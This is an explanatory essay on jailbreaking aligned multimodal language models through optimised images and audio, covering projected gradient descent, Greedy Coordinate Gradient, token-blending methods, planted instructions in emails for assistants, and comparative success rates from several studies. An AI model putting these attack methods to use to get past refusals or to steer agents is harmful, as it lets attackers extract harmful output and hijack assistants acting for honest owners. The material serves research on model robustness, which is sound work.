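# Image and audio inputs as a continuous route for attacks on aligned language models

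## How do images and sounds enter a language model?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Companies that offer such models as assistants train them further to help with ordinary requests and refuse harmful ones, and people have looked for ways around the refusals ever since, mostly by rewording the request. Many current models also accept pictures, and some accept sound, which gives attackers a second route. An attacker can repeatedly make small changes to the numbers that make up a photograph or recording until the model complies with a request it would have refused. Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, and Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, showed within weeks of each other that this works on open models with image inputs. It works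 because a picture reaches the model in a different way from a sentence.

### From a sentence to vectors

Before a language model processes a sentence, software called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are mostly words and pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each token with its number in that vocabulary. Gemma 4, a family of models with public weights, has a vocabulary of about 262,000 entries (Gemma Team, Google DeepMind, *Gemma 4 Technical Report*, 2026). Each number picks out one row of a large table. This row, called the token's embedding, is a list of a few thousand numbers that stay fixed after training. In the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4, the table holds about a billion numbers, or roughly 3,800 per entry.

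A ten-token sentence therefore becomes ten rows, stacked in order. The model's layers process these rows and produce a probability for every possible next token. Someone typing into the model can choose which rows go in and in what order, but can't enter a row that isn't in the table or change one by half a percent.

### From pixels to vectors

A digital photograph is a grid of numbers, three per pixel (red, green and blue), each usually between 0 and 255. *Attention-Free and Lightweight Token Reduction for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the typical design for feeding these numbers into a language model. A vision encoder turns the picture into a sequence of feature vectors, a projector maps each vector into the language model's embedding space, and the language model takes the results as input together with the text embeddings. This process involves no table lookup for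 the image. Papers often call the projected vectors "visual tokens", which is a little misleading because they aren't in any vocabulary; "image vectors" is plainer.

The encoder is usually a Vision Transformer. It cuts the picture into square patches and computes a feature vector for each patch, taking the other patches into account. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into patches 14 pixels wide, gives 16 rows of 16 patches, or 256 in all.

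Many of the early attacks used two models from 2023. One is *MiniGPT-4* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which was built almost entirely from existing parts. It aims to imitate OpenAI's GPT-4 but is otherwise unrelated to it. Its language model is Vicuna, an open chatbot. Its image side comes from *BLIP-2* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023), which places a small network called a Q-Former behind the image encoder. The Q-Former uses 32 learned query vectors to gather information from the encoder's features, so it outputs 32 vectors whatever the resolution of the picture. In one of BLIP-2's configurations, this reduces 257 feature vectors of 1,024 numbers each to 32 vectors of 768.

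Zhu and colleagues added a single linear layer (one matrix multiplication) to bring these 32 vectors to the width of Vicuna's embeddings. They trained only that layer, first for about ten hours on about five million pairs of images and captions, then for seven minutes on about 3,500 pairs with more careful descriptions. The encoder, the Q-Former and Vicuna stayed frozen, so their weights did not change. In use, the 32 vectors sit inside the user's message between markers for the start and end of the image, followed by the typed question. Zhu and colleagues call the projected vectors a soft prompt, a term for freely tuned embeddings that match no token.

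*Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents LLaVA, which has no bottleneck. LLaVA takes the grid of features Z from CLIP, an encoder trained to match pictures with their captions, and multiplies it by a matrix W. The result, H = W·Z, is a sequence of vectors with the same dimension as the word embeddings. Liu and colleagues first trained only W, on 595,000 captioned images. They then trained W and the language model together on 158,000 examples of questions and instructions about images. They kept the encoder frozen in both stages.

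In both models, a small change to a pixel makes a small change to the vectors that the language model receives. Stored pixel values change in steps of 1/255 of the full range, but neither model rounds the resulting vectors to the nearest row of the embedding table.

### What developers publish about current models

Recent models still use this arrangement. *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026) describes a model with one linear adapter between the encoder and the language model. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a two-layer network that merges each two-by-two block of features into one vector. According to *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026), the encoder of Kimi K3 has 27 layers and about 0.4 billion parameters. *GroundAnything* (2026) connects that encoder to a language model of about four billion parameters through a projector of 27 million parameters. It also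 reserves vocabulary entries for the start of an image, its end and the image itself.

Most Gemma 4 models follow the same plan, and the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* gives a small worked example. The software resizes an image to 96 by 192 pixels, or 192 by 96, and divides it into 72 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The encoder computes a vector for each patch, a pooling step combines these vectors in blocks of nine, and the resulting eight vectors go to the language model. In real use, the limit can be as high as 1,120 vectors per image.

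The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 is an exception because it has no vision encoder. It divides an image into patches of 48 by 48 pixels, each represented by 6,912 numbers. A single matrix multiplication maps each patch into the language model's embedding space, with information about its position added. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (2026) counts this model and Inkling, from Thinking Machines Lab, as the first large models with public weights to handle text, images and audio this way. Removing the encoder removes most of the processing between pixels and embeddings, but the embeddings are still computed from the pixels rather than looked up in a table. Other designs convert an image into discrete codes before it reaches the language model, which changes the attacker's problem.

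Some models also feed image features into their inner layers. Flamingo, an early DeepMind system, does this through extra attention layers inside the language model, as Li and colleagues explain. Qwen3-VL uses a lighter method called DeepStack, which takes features from three depths of the vision encoder, projects them, and adds them to the vectors passing through the first three layers of the language model. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) finds a variant of this method in the Granite models. In all these models, the image directly affects inner layers that typed text reaches only through the layers below.

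Little public information exists about how closed models process images. In 2023 Carlini and colleagues noted that OpenAI had not disclosed how GPT-4 did so. Even basic facts about more recent systems are missing from tables compiled by outside researchers. *Beyond 'One Language, One Script'* (2026) gives parameter counts for the open models it tested but leaves the cell blank for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4.1 Fast, and the Gemma team's own leaderboard lists neither the size nor the architecture type of Claude Fable 5. Gemma 4 shares its tokenizer with Google's closed Gemini models, but that does not establish how Gemini processes images. Outsiders can describe how they submit images to closed models. *Not Truly Multilingual* (2026), for example, sent JPEG files over the internet to the same four models. It is a reasonable guess, but only a guess, that closed models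 also turn such files into continuous vectors.

### Sound

A recording is a waveform, a list of air-pressure readings, commonly taken 16,000 times per second for speech. The two smallest Gemma 4 models process audio in 40-millisecond chunks. A fixed calculation first converts the sound into a kind of spectrogram, a table of how much energy falls in each frequency band at each moment. An encoder with 305 million parameters then turns this table into vectors for the language model. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* states that no step rounds these vectors to entries in a codebook and that the language model receives "continuous representations".

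The encoder-free model also skips the spectrogram. It splits the sound into 40-millisecond chunks, 25 per second, and projects the 640 raw readings in each chunk directly into the embedding space.

*Youtu-Parsing-Omni* (2026) describes a model in which images and audio share most of one encoder. Each input type has its own small network before the shared part, which converts raw data to a common format, and another after it, which shortens the sequence and projects it to the language model's width. What makes pixels useful to an attacker should therefore broadly apply to sound too, though people notice different things in sounds and images, and a waveform contains many more numbers than it seems to.

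### What refusal training changes, and how an attack undoes it

A model trained only on web text continues a harmful request about as readily as any other. Qi and colleagues summarise the two main ways developers change this. Instruction tuning trains the model on examples of requests with the desired responses. Reinforcement learning from human feedback first trains a second model to predict which answers people prefer, then adjusts the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. Here, an aligned model is one that has learned, by these or similar methods, to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests.

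Both methods alter the model's weights to make refusal a very probable response to a harmful request. The probability of compliance becomes very small but does not fall to zero, though companies may add separate filters around the model. MiniGPT-4's refusals come from Vicuna's earlier fine-tuning on text, because image input was added without changing Vicuna's weights. Developers of newer models also test image inputs. The Gemma team measured policy violations for both image and text inputs, with filters off, and reported few.

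An attacker wants to raise that small probability. Let x be the input under the attacker's control (here an image or a sound), q the request, and y the response the attacker wants. The attack loss is

L(x) = −log p(y | x, q),

where p(y | x, q) is the probability that the model gives to y after receiving x and q. If the probability is one in a thousand, the loss is about 6.9 (with natural logarithms); at one half it is about 0.7; at certainty it is zero. Since the model produces y one token at a time, the loss is a sum with one term per token, each conditional on the tokens before it. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, write it in this form and point out that it is the ordinary training objective of these models. Training lowers it by changing the weights, and the attacker lowers it by changing x.

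In practice, y does not have to be a whole answer. Carlini and colleagues targeted only the first few tokens of a harmful reply because they had found that a model that starts this way tends to continue on its own. Qi and colleagues tuned their image without q, summing the loss over 66 harmful sentences, because they hoped one image would work with requests they had never tried.

An attacker lowers the loss by using its gradient, which shows whether the loss would rise or fall, and how fast, if each number in the input were increased slightly. Backpropagation computes the whole gradient by working backwards through the network from output to input. This works even when the model is frozen. To train MiniGPT-4's projector, Zhu and colleagues had to carry the gradient back through a frozen Vicuna. An attacker carries it further, through the projector, the Q-Former and the encoder to the pixels.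 The attacker then changes every pixel slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, recomputes the gradient and repeats.

The result is an adversarial example, an input optimised to make a model behave in a way its developer did not intend. The term comes from image classification, where researchers had found by 2014 that tiny changes to a photograph could make a network mislabel it. When the encoder feeds a language model, the attacker can target any text the model can write.

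### Access and motive

How much of this an attacker can do depends on access. White-box access means having the model's weights, and therefore its gradients. Anyone can have this for a model such as Gemma 4, which Google DeepMind offers for download. Black-box access means sending inputs and seeing outputs, as a customer of a closed model does. An attacker with black-box access has to search by trial and error, or tune an image on an open model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the closed one. Usage varies a little, since Malik and colleagues apply "black-box" to an attacker who has the weights and gradients but does not know what random changes the operator makes to each image before the model receives it.

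Carlini and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of attacker by what they want. One is a malicious user, who wants the model to produce something it would normally refuse to produce. Because this user has no one to deceive, the image can look like coloured static, and any pixel can take any value.

A malicious third party plants the image where someone else's system will process it, for example in an email handled by an automated assistant. The assistant's owner is honest and may look at the picture, so the attacker has reason to make it look ordinary. Researchers model this constraint with a perturbation budget, the largest change allowed to any value. A budget of 16/255 lets each colour value move by at most 16 of its 255 steps. The attacker also does not know the request q, because the owner writes it. The response the attacker wants may look harmless. An email assistant should forward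 a message when its owner asks, so training a model to refuse harmful requests offers little protection when the instruction comes from a stranger's picture.

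## Why is an attack easier to search for in an image than in text?

An attacker who has a model's weights can follow the gradient of the attack loss to alter a photograph, and the result is still a valid photograph. The attacker can also compute the gradient for a typed prompt, but following it produces vectors that nobody can type. Most of the extra work in attacking through text is finding real tokens that have the same effect as those vectors.

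### Every pixel moves at once

The standard method for images is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used it both to attack image classifiers and to train them to resist attack. In the notation of the previous section, one step is

x_new = Π( x − α · sign(∇L(x)) ).

Here x is the full list of pixel values and ∇L(x) is the gradient. The sign function reduces each number in the gradient to +1 or −1, so every pixel value moves by the same small amount α, in whichever direction lowers the loss. (Mądry and colleagues write a plus sign because their attacker wants to raise a classifier's loss.)

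The symbol Π stands for the projection, which returns the picture to the set of allowed inputs. If the budget is 16/255 and a pixel value started at 100, it must stay between 84 and 116, so the projection moves a value of 118 back to 116. Values must also stay between 0 and 255, which *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes as simple clipping, and this is the only limit for a malicious user.

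Each step of the search requires one forward pass through the model to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient. A single step can change all 150,528 values in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels.

To test whether repeated small steps can get stuck at a poor solution, Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended in many different places but with very similar losses, and the loss levelled off after a small number of steps. These were small classifiers of handwritten digits and tiny photographs, so the result may not carry over to language models, but it suggests that an attacker working on an image doesn't need a lucky starting point.

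### Small changes add up

Why should changes too small to see have a large effect? Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave an answer that starts from the simplest possible model, one whose score is a weighted sum of its inputs, w · x. Adding a perturbation η changes the score by w · η. If no entry of η may be larger than ε, the attacker does best by setting every entry to +ε or −ε to match the sign of its weight. The score then rises by

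ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|) = ε · m · d,

where d is the number of inputs and m is the average absolute weight. The budget limits each change separately, but the total effect grows with the number of inputs.

For a small enough change, any smooth loss behaves like a weighted sum, with the gradient as the weights. The picture above has 150,528 values on a scale from 0 to 1. If the average absolute gradient were 0.01 (an invented figure), moving every value by 1/255 in the direction that lowers the loss, a change no one could see, would reduce it by about 0.01 × 150,528 / 255, or 5.9. If the model began with a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving the attacker's chosen response, its loss would fall from 6.9 to about 1.0, which corresponds to a probability of 37 per cent.

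Random noise of the same size barely changes the loss, because its effects mostly cancel. If the gradients are of similar size, the typical change is ε · m · √d, here about 0.015, which is 388 times less than the change from a deliberate attack. The same cancellation helps an attacker who has to round the picture to whole pixel values before saving it. Rounding errors point in no particular direction, so in this example they would typically change the loss by less than 0.01.

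The straight-line estimate becomes unreliable as the budget grows. At 16/255, it predicts a fall of 94 in a loss that started at 6.9 and can't go below zero. It must break down well before that, so PGD recomputes the gradient after each step. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the straight-line assumption on image classifiers and found that it failed. The networks were more non-linear in the direction of the gradient's signs than in a random direction.

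Goodfellow and colleagues' argument is strongest for a linear classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s, where their formula is exact. Moving each pixel by a quarter of its range raised the error rate from 1.6 to 99 per cent. For deep networks, the argument is best read as an explanation of how tiny changes to many pixels can add up. It doesn't fully explain why adversarial examples exist.

### The same step on a token

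Now suppose the attacker controls 20 tokens at the end of a prompt. In Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat, each token's embedding has 4,096 numbers, so the 20 embeddings contain 81,920, about half as many as the picture. The attacker can compute the gradient for all of these numbers and take the same kind of step, and the loss will fall.

The new vectors, however, no longer match any rows of the embedding table, so the attacker has to replace each with the nearest row to turn them back into text. After a small step, the nearest row is usually the original one, which leaves the prompt unchanged. After a large step, it may belong to a different token, but that token's embedding also differs from the improved vector in thousands of other directions, and those differences can easily cancel the improvement. Rounding an embedding can move it further than the attack did, whereas rounding a pixel moves it by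 at most half a step on a scale of 0 to 255.

Attacks on text succeed less often when the optimized vectors must be rounded to real tokens. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, let all the vectors vary freely, which requires control of the model's internals. Llama-2-7B-Chat began to comply with every request in their test after an average of 8.8 forward and backward passes. Chacko, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models Using Regularized Relaxation*, ran an attack of this type on the same model but rounded the resulting vectors to the nearest tokens. It succeeded on 5 or 6 per cent of requests, depending on the scoring threshold. The two teams used different requests and scored the answers differently, so comparing their results gives only a rough idea of how much rounding weakens an attack.

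*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes a harmless version of the experiment, which tried to make two small models answer in German. When 20 freely tuned vectors replaced 20 real tokens, one model answered in German on 93 per cent of prompts and the other on 97 per cent after 150 steps. The study concludes that the search over real tokens limits the text version.

An attack is easier to search for in an image because the attacker can improve the image gradually, using the gradient as a reliable guide to each small change. Text doesn't allow this, because there are no intermediate values to try between one token and another. The number of possible inputs doesn't explain the difference, since it is far larger for images. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives about 10^90 suffixes of 20 tokens, whereas most of an image's 150,528 values can take 33 settings each within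 a perturbation budget of 16/255.

### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

In June 2023, Carlini and colleagues could not get either of two existing text attacks to succeed more than 8 per cent of the time on Vicuna. They predicted that better search methods would change this. A month later, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced one, called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). GCG leaves the user's request unchanged and tunes a suffix, a string of tokens placed after the request, so that the model begins its answer by agreeing to the request.

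GCG uses the gradient to decide which tokens are worth trying, and never to move a vector. Each step has four parts:

1. A backward pass gives the gradient of the loss at each position in the suffix. Multiplying it by every row of the embedding table gives one score for each token in the vocabulary, which estimates how the loss would change if that token stood there.
2. For each of the 20 positions, the program keeps the 256 tokens with the best scores. This leaves 5,120 possible swaps.
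3. It picks 512 of these swaps at random, each of which changes a single token, and runs the model on each resulting prompt to get the true loss.
4. It keeps the prompt with the lowest loss and starts again.

The third part is necessary because the scores are unreliable. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, but swapping one token for another is a large change. *TAO-Attack* (2026) points out that the scores multiply how well a swap lines up with the gradient by how far it moves the embedding, so a distant token in a poor direction can outrank a nearby one in a good direction. Testing each candidate on the true loss catches many such mistakes, so the shortlist can be quite rough. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces the backward pass with a prediction of the gradient that takes less compute, and leaves the testing unchanged.

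Testing also takes most of the computation. Zou and colleagues ran 500 steps, which makes 256,000 trial prompts for one suffix. A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so a PGD step takes about as much as three forward passes. A GCG step on an input of the same length takes about as much as 515 forward passes and changes only one token. A universal suffix, meant to work with many requests, takes even more computation because each trial suffix has to be tested with all the requests in use. Zou and colleagues tuned theirs on up to 25 requests.

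GCG worked far better than earlier methods. When Zou and colleagues tested it on 100 exact harmful sentences, it made Vicuna-7B produce 88 and Llama-2-7B-Chat produce 57. When any attempt to comply counted as success, suffixes tuned for single requests worked on 99 per cent of them for Vicuna and 56 per cent for Llama-2. One universal suffix per model worked on 98 per cent of requests not used to tune it for Vicuna and 84 per cent for Llama-2. AutoPrompt, a similar older method, produced only 25 per cent of the exact sentences from Vicuna and 3 per cent from Llama-2. The main difference is that AutoPrompt chooses one position in advance at each step and tries swaps only there, while GCG spreads the same number of tests across all positions.

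### How far to trust the success rates

Other teams have had mixed results with GCG. *Sockpuppetting* (2026) found published success rates for it on Llama-2-7B ranging from 23.7 to 88 per cent. The rates differ partly because people measured different things. Zou and colleagues reported 88 per cent for a universal suffix on the requests they had tuned it on, but 56 per cent for single requests. The rates also vary by chance, since GCG picks its candidates at random. In *Sockpuppetting*'s own runs on newer Gemma and Llama models, GCG did about as well as sending the request with no suffix, though the program stopped early when it found no improvement, which may have lowered its success rate.

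Scoring matters at least as much. Many studies count an attack as successful if the answer contains none of about 30 stock phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", so even a nonsensical answer can count as a success. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) prints the list. In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) scored the same answers by phrase list and by asking GPT-4o whether they were harmful. Switching from the phrase list to GPT-4o lowered the success rate from 93.3 to 62.6 per cent on a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and from 68.7 to 39.9 per cent on a Llama model with one billion.

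On GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, Tan and colleagues' attack succeeded only 4 per cent of the time, as judged by GPT-4o. They attribute the decline to model size, since a larger model's loss may be harder to search. That may be right, but the three models also differ in developer and safety training. The search was also small. It tried 100 candidates per step for 200 steps, less than a tenth of the trials that Zou and colleagues ran.

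GCG still works on some recent models. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) used it on Qwen3-4B to plant instructions in material the model was processing for someone else. The attack succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time with a suffix tuned for a single task and 47.5 per cent with a universal suffix.

### Blending tokens and converting back

Another family of methods, called continuous relaxation, keeps text continuous, like an image, for as long as possible. Each position in the suffix holds a blend of tokens, such as 60 per cent "river" and 40 per cent "lake". Every token in the vocabulary has a weight, and the weights are never negative and add up to one. The model receives the weighted average of the token embeddings. Because the weights can change by tiny amounts, the attacker can use the gradient to adjust all positions at once.

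At the end, the attacker has to choose one token for each position, usually the one with the largest weight. If that is "river", the 40 per cent of "lake" is lost, along with whatever it contributed to the attack. When Zou and colleagues tried GBDA, an early method of this kind, it did not get either model to produce any of the exact sentences. PEZ, which also tunes continuous vectors but rounds them to real tokens each time before running the model, did no better.

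*Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (Geisler, Wollschläger et al., 2024) made the conversion less damaging by controlling the blends during the search. After each gradient step, a projection makes the weights valid again and sets many of them to exactly zero. A second projection concentrates the remaining weight on fewer tokens. The program then picks the token with the most weight at each position, computes the loss of the resulting real prompt, and keeps the best prompt found so far. In one run, this narrowed the choice from about 65,000 tokens per position to about 10.

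With 60 seconds per request on Vicuna, this method succeeded on 87 per cent of requests, compared with 83 per cent for GCG and 40 per cent for GBDA. It ran 28.2 steps per second, compared with 0.3 for GCG. The success rates were measured with the phrase list, and Geisler and colleagues had tuned their settings on Vicuna. When Chacko and colleagues compared this method with GCG on five models, GCG did better on four and the results on Vicuna were mixed. Geisler and colleagues say that their method sometimes needs many steps to find a better real prompt, and that real prompts seem much harder to find than blended ones.

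Later methods change parts of this procedure. Chacko and colleagues tune embeddings directly and add a penalty that pulls them towards the average embedding, which brings them closer to real tokens. This raised the success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat from the 5 or 6 per cent mentioned above to between 31.5 and 38 per cent. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models* (2025) changes how the weights are updated. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (2026) describes Soft-GCG, a blended version of GCG intended to run faster. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) samples the model's answers and uses them to tune the prompt, instead of aiming for an answer with one fixed opening. Its program still converts the blend to real tokens at every step.

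*GhostPrompt* (2026) combines an image and a text suffix in a single attack. The program updates the image by following the gradient directly. For the text suffix, it has to set up a blend of tokens at each position, tune the blends, and then pick the most probable token from each.

### What newer text optimisers have achieved

There are now more than 30 successors and rivals to GCG. *Breadth Beats Depth* (2026) lists some that change the target phrase, the starting suffix or the positions of the tuned tokens, and adds one that runs several short searches and continues the most promising. The most useful comparison comes from *Claudini* (2026), which gave 33 existing methods the same amount of computation, whereas teams tend to test their own methods with their own settings. Each method had to find 15 tokens that would make a model output 10 randomly chosen tokens, which is a severe test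 because no trick of phrasing helps with random targets.

In the study, AI agents also wrote, tested and improved new search programs, starting from the 33 methods. Some of the results are below, averaged over five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters.

| Method | How it searches | Average loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent-written method | Blended tokens | 1.85 |
| I-GCG with tuned settings | Token swaps | 2.51 |
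| I-GCG-LSGM, best existing method as published | Token swaps | 3.23 |
| GCG | Token swaps | 4.43 |
| Geisler and colleagues' PGD | Blended tokens | 4.44 |
| ADC | Blends gradually forced down to single tokens | 4.47 |
| Best-of-N | Random changes, no gradient | 15.73 |
| Chacko and colleagues' method | Embeddings, then nearest token | 16.48 |

With equal compute, GCG and the two better blending methods perform equally well. Random changes do poorly, so the gradient clearly helps even for text. The bottom two rows need careful reading, because the study removed features designed for jailbreaking from several methods, including Best-of-N, and warns that a low rank here doesn't make a method weak in its intended use. Still, Chacko and colleagues reported that their method beat GCG and ran about 100 times faster, and this comparison shows no such advantage.

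The best agent-written program builds on ADC, mostly by combining published ideas and tuning their settings. Against GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, which OpenAI built to label messages as safe or unsafe, the project's best program succeeded on 80 per cent of test requests, compared with 48 per cent for the best existing method. Against Meta-SecAlign-70B, which Meta trained to ignore instructions planted in untrusted text, the figures were 100 and 82 per cent, though the attacker only had to make the model output a single word.

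So by 2026, an attacker with a model's weights could often find a text attack that works, even against a model trained to resist one. The computation needed to find one has not fallen nearly as much. *Claudini* allowed enough computation per random target for roughly 100,000 forward and backward passes through a 7-billion-parameter model on inputs of that length. Schwinn and colleagues needed fewer than nine with freely moving vectors, though their task, getting the model to start complying, was much easier. Neither study attacked a model through an image, so they can't show how image and text attacks compare on the same model.

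### Attacks that need no gradient

Long before GCG, people got around refusals without a gradient-guided search, by inventing a role for the model or claiming to be researchers. This required neither the weights nor any mathematics. Rewording can also make a failed gradient-based attack succeed. When Zou and colleagues' suffixes failed on some requests to GPT-3.5, one of the team spent up to 30 seconds on each, rewording the readable part of the prompt, and the model then complied with nearly all of them.

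Language models can also write prompts that get around refusals, again without a gradient. *Dynamic Deep Prompt Optimization for Defending Against Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs* (2026) describes a method called PAIR, in which an attacking model writes a prompt, then repeatedly reads the target's answer and revises the prompt. PAIR needs only the access an ordinary customer has. The agents in *Claudini* instead wrote search programs that still depend on the target's gradients.

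Rewording a prompt works through its meaning, so it can succeed even though tokens are discrete. The difficulty of searching for a suffix is therefore weak evidence that a text-only model is safe. It is much better evidence that an image gives an attacker an automatic search that takes little compute and needs no persuasive writing.

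## What happened when the same models were attacked through text and through images?

In June 2023, two teams compared text attacks with image attacks. Carlini and colleagues attacked the chatbot Vicuna through text, then attacked several models through images, including two that use Vicuna as their language model. Qi and colleagues attacked a single model, MiniGPT-4, both ways. Image attacks worked far better than text attacks in the first study and better, though unevenly, in the second. Both teams' text attacks look weak by later standards, and later comparisons have produced closer or mixed results.

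### Thirty tokens in a chat message

Carlini and colleagues began each text test with a harmless conversation from a public collection. The attacker had to make the model's next reply contain a particular toxic phrase of one to three tokens by adding up to 30 tokens to the user's message and changing nothing else. The attacker did not control the last tokens before the reply, because chat software adds a marker after each message to show that it is the model's turn. Earlier work on one of the attacks had let the attacker control those tokens, which makes the task much easier.

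The team tried two existing methods, ARCA, which swaps tokens, and GBDA, the early blending method from the previous section. With the extra tokens placed after the user's question, ARCA succeeded 84 per cent of the time on GPT-2, an old model with no chat training. It succeeded 61 per cent of the time on a version of LLaMA that had learned to chat but not to refuse, and 8 per cent of the time on Vicuna, which had learned both. GBDA's success rates on the same three models were 16, 10 and 1 per cent.

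These figures are doubtful evidence that refusal training works, because ARCA also failed on a model without it. When the tokens were placed before the question, ARCA succeeded 67 per cent of the time on GPT-2 and 6 per cent on Vicuna, but only 2 per cent on LLaMA, which had no refusal training. The most likely explanation is that ARCA could not control a reply unless its tokens were close to it, and the same weakness may explain much of its failure on Vicuna.

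A reply counted as a success if the phrase appeared anywhere in it. A few of Vicuna's replies counted even though they went on to call the phrase a joke or inappropriate. The text attacks were failing despite this loose scoring, which can only raise the success rate.

### Tests with a known solution

When an attack fails, either no successful input exists or the attacker's program didn't find one. Carlini and colleagues told these cases apart by building tests for which they already knew a solution.

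They took short fragments of Wikipedia text that GPT-2 nearly always continues in the same way, such as "Barack", which it follows with "Obama". They placed other tokens in front of each fragment, trying up to a million combinations, and recorded how GPT-2 continued each one. With "The first name [" in front, for example, the likely continuation of "Barack" is a closing bracket. They used the rarest of these continuations as the target. An attack passed the test if it found any tokens that, placed in front of the fragment, made GPT-2 produce the target.

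ARCA passed 11.1 per cent of these tests and GBDA passed 3.1 per cent. When the team allowed the attacks ten times as many tokens as the known solution needed, ARCA still passed only 30.6 per cent and GBDA 9.5 per cent.

Researchers often judge how secure a model is by attacking it, but the reliability of that judgement depends on how strong the attack is. ARCA missed almost nine in ten solutions on a small, old model that nobody had trained to resist anything, so its failures on Vicuna are very weak evidence that Vicuna is secure.

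The tests do not show that Vicuna is insecure, either. Their targets were harmless tokens, which the team deliberately chose to have a probability of about one in a million. Brute force also required too much compute to run on larger models. If many different inputs lead a model to a harmful reply, finding one of them could be easier than passing these tests.

### The same phrases through a picture

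Carlini and colleagues then let the attacker supply an image instead of extra tokens. They had chosen the 30-token limit for this comparison because MiniGPT-4 turns an image into 32 vectors. The conversations and target phrases came from the same collections as before. Each search started from random noise and ran for up to 500 steps of PGD, with no effective limit on how much the pixels could change.

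The attack succeeded every time on two versions of MiniGPT-4, on LLaVA, and on LLaMA Adapter, which feeds image information into the language model's inner layers.

The changes to the images were small, although the attack set no limit on their size. The team measured distortion by squaring the change to each pixel value, adding up the squares and taking the square root. The average distortion was 2.51 and 2.71 for the two versions of MiniGPT-4, 3.91 for LLaMA Adapter and 0.86 for LLaVA. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the picture is 224 by 224 pixels, a distortion of 2.51 is equivalent to changing every value by between one and two steps out of 255. LLaVA's figure is equivalent to about half a step.

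Carlini and colleagues describe LLaVA as ten times more vulnerable than the other models, but their figures give a factor of between three and five. They leave the cause to future work. LLaVA lacks MiniGPT-4's 32-vector bottleneck, so an attacker may have more vectors to manipulate, but the paper does not test this explanation.

The altered pictures also affected answers to ordinary requests. When the team asked MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA to describe a painting of a woman, both models described the original politely but insulted her in response to the altered version.

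Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text attack might also make an aligned model produce harmful output. They reasoned that the image attacks had shown that some vectors in the embedding space make these models misbehave, and that the brute-force tests had found solutions that existing text attacks missed.

These reasons make the conjecture plausible but don't prove it. The vectors an image produces may not be close to the embeddings of any real tokens, so a successful image attack doesn't guarantee that a successful text attack exists. The evidence came a month later, when GCG succeeded on Vicuna.

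### One model and one loss

This comparison is limited because Carlini and colleagues ran their text attacks only on Vicuna, not on the models that took images. Qi and colleagues avoided this problem by attacking the 13-billion-parameter version of MiniGPT-4 through both text and images. In the text attack, they optimized 32 tokens in place of the 32 image vectors. They ran both attacks for 5,000 steps to minimize the same loss on the same 66 derogatory sentences.

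The text search took about 12 times as much computation as the image search and still ended with a higher loss, even when the image had to stay within 16/255 of a photograph of a panda.

The team then combined each tuned input with 40 harmful requests, sampled ten answers per request, and read the answers to see whether the model had complied. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers in each category. "Hostility to humanity" covers requests for ill will towards all of humanity.

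| Input | Attacks on identity groups | Disinformation | Violence or crime | Hostility to humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary picture, no attack | 26.2 | 48.9 | 50.1 | 20.0 |
| Altered picture, 16/255 | 61.5 | 58.9 | 80.0 | 50.0 |
| Altered picture, 32/255 | 70.0 | 74.4 | 87.3 | 73.3 |
| Altered picture, 64/255 | 77.7 | 84.4 | 81.3 | 53.3 |
| Altered picture, no limit | 78.5 | 91.1 | 84.0 | 63.3 |
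| 32 tuned tokens | 58.5 | 68.9 | 24.0 | 26.7 |

The top row is the baseline for the others. With no attack, MiniGPT-4 already complied between 20 and 50 per cent of the time. An image altered without limit raised its compliance with violent or criminal requests from 50.1 to 84.0 per cent, a gain of 34 points.

The text attack did reasonably well in two categories, and on disinformation it beat the image attack that had the smallest budget. On violence and crime, however, it cut compliance from 50.1 to 24.0 per cent. The subject of the 66 sentences can't fully explain this, because the images came from the same sentences and raised compliance in that category. Perhaps the strange tokens distracted the model from the request. The comparison lacks a control with 32 random tokens, which would have helped to test this.

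The last column deserves little weight. The percentages fit a division of the 40 requests into groups of 13, 9, 15 and 3. If that division is right, the last column rests on only 30 answers per row, and the text attack's gain there is two answers. Overall compliance would then be about 40 per cent with no attack, 45 per cent with the tuned tokens, 67 per cent with the smallest-budget picture and 82 per cent with the unlimited one.

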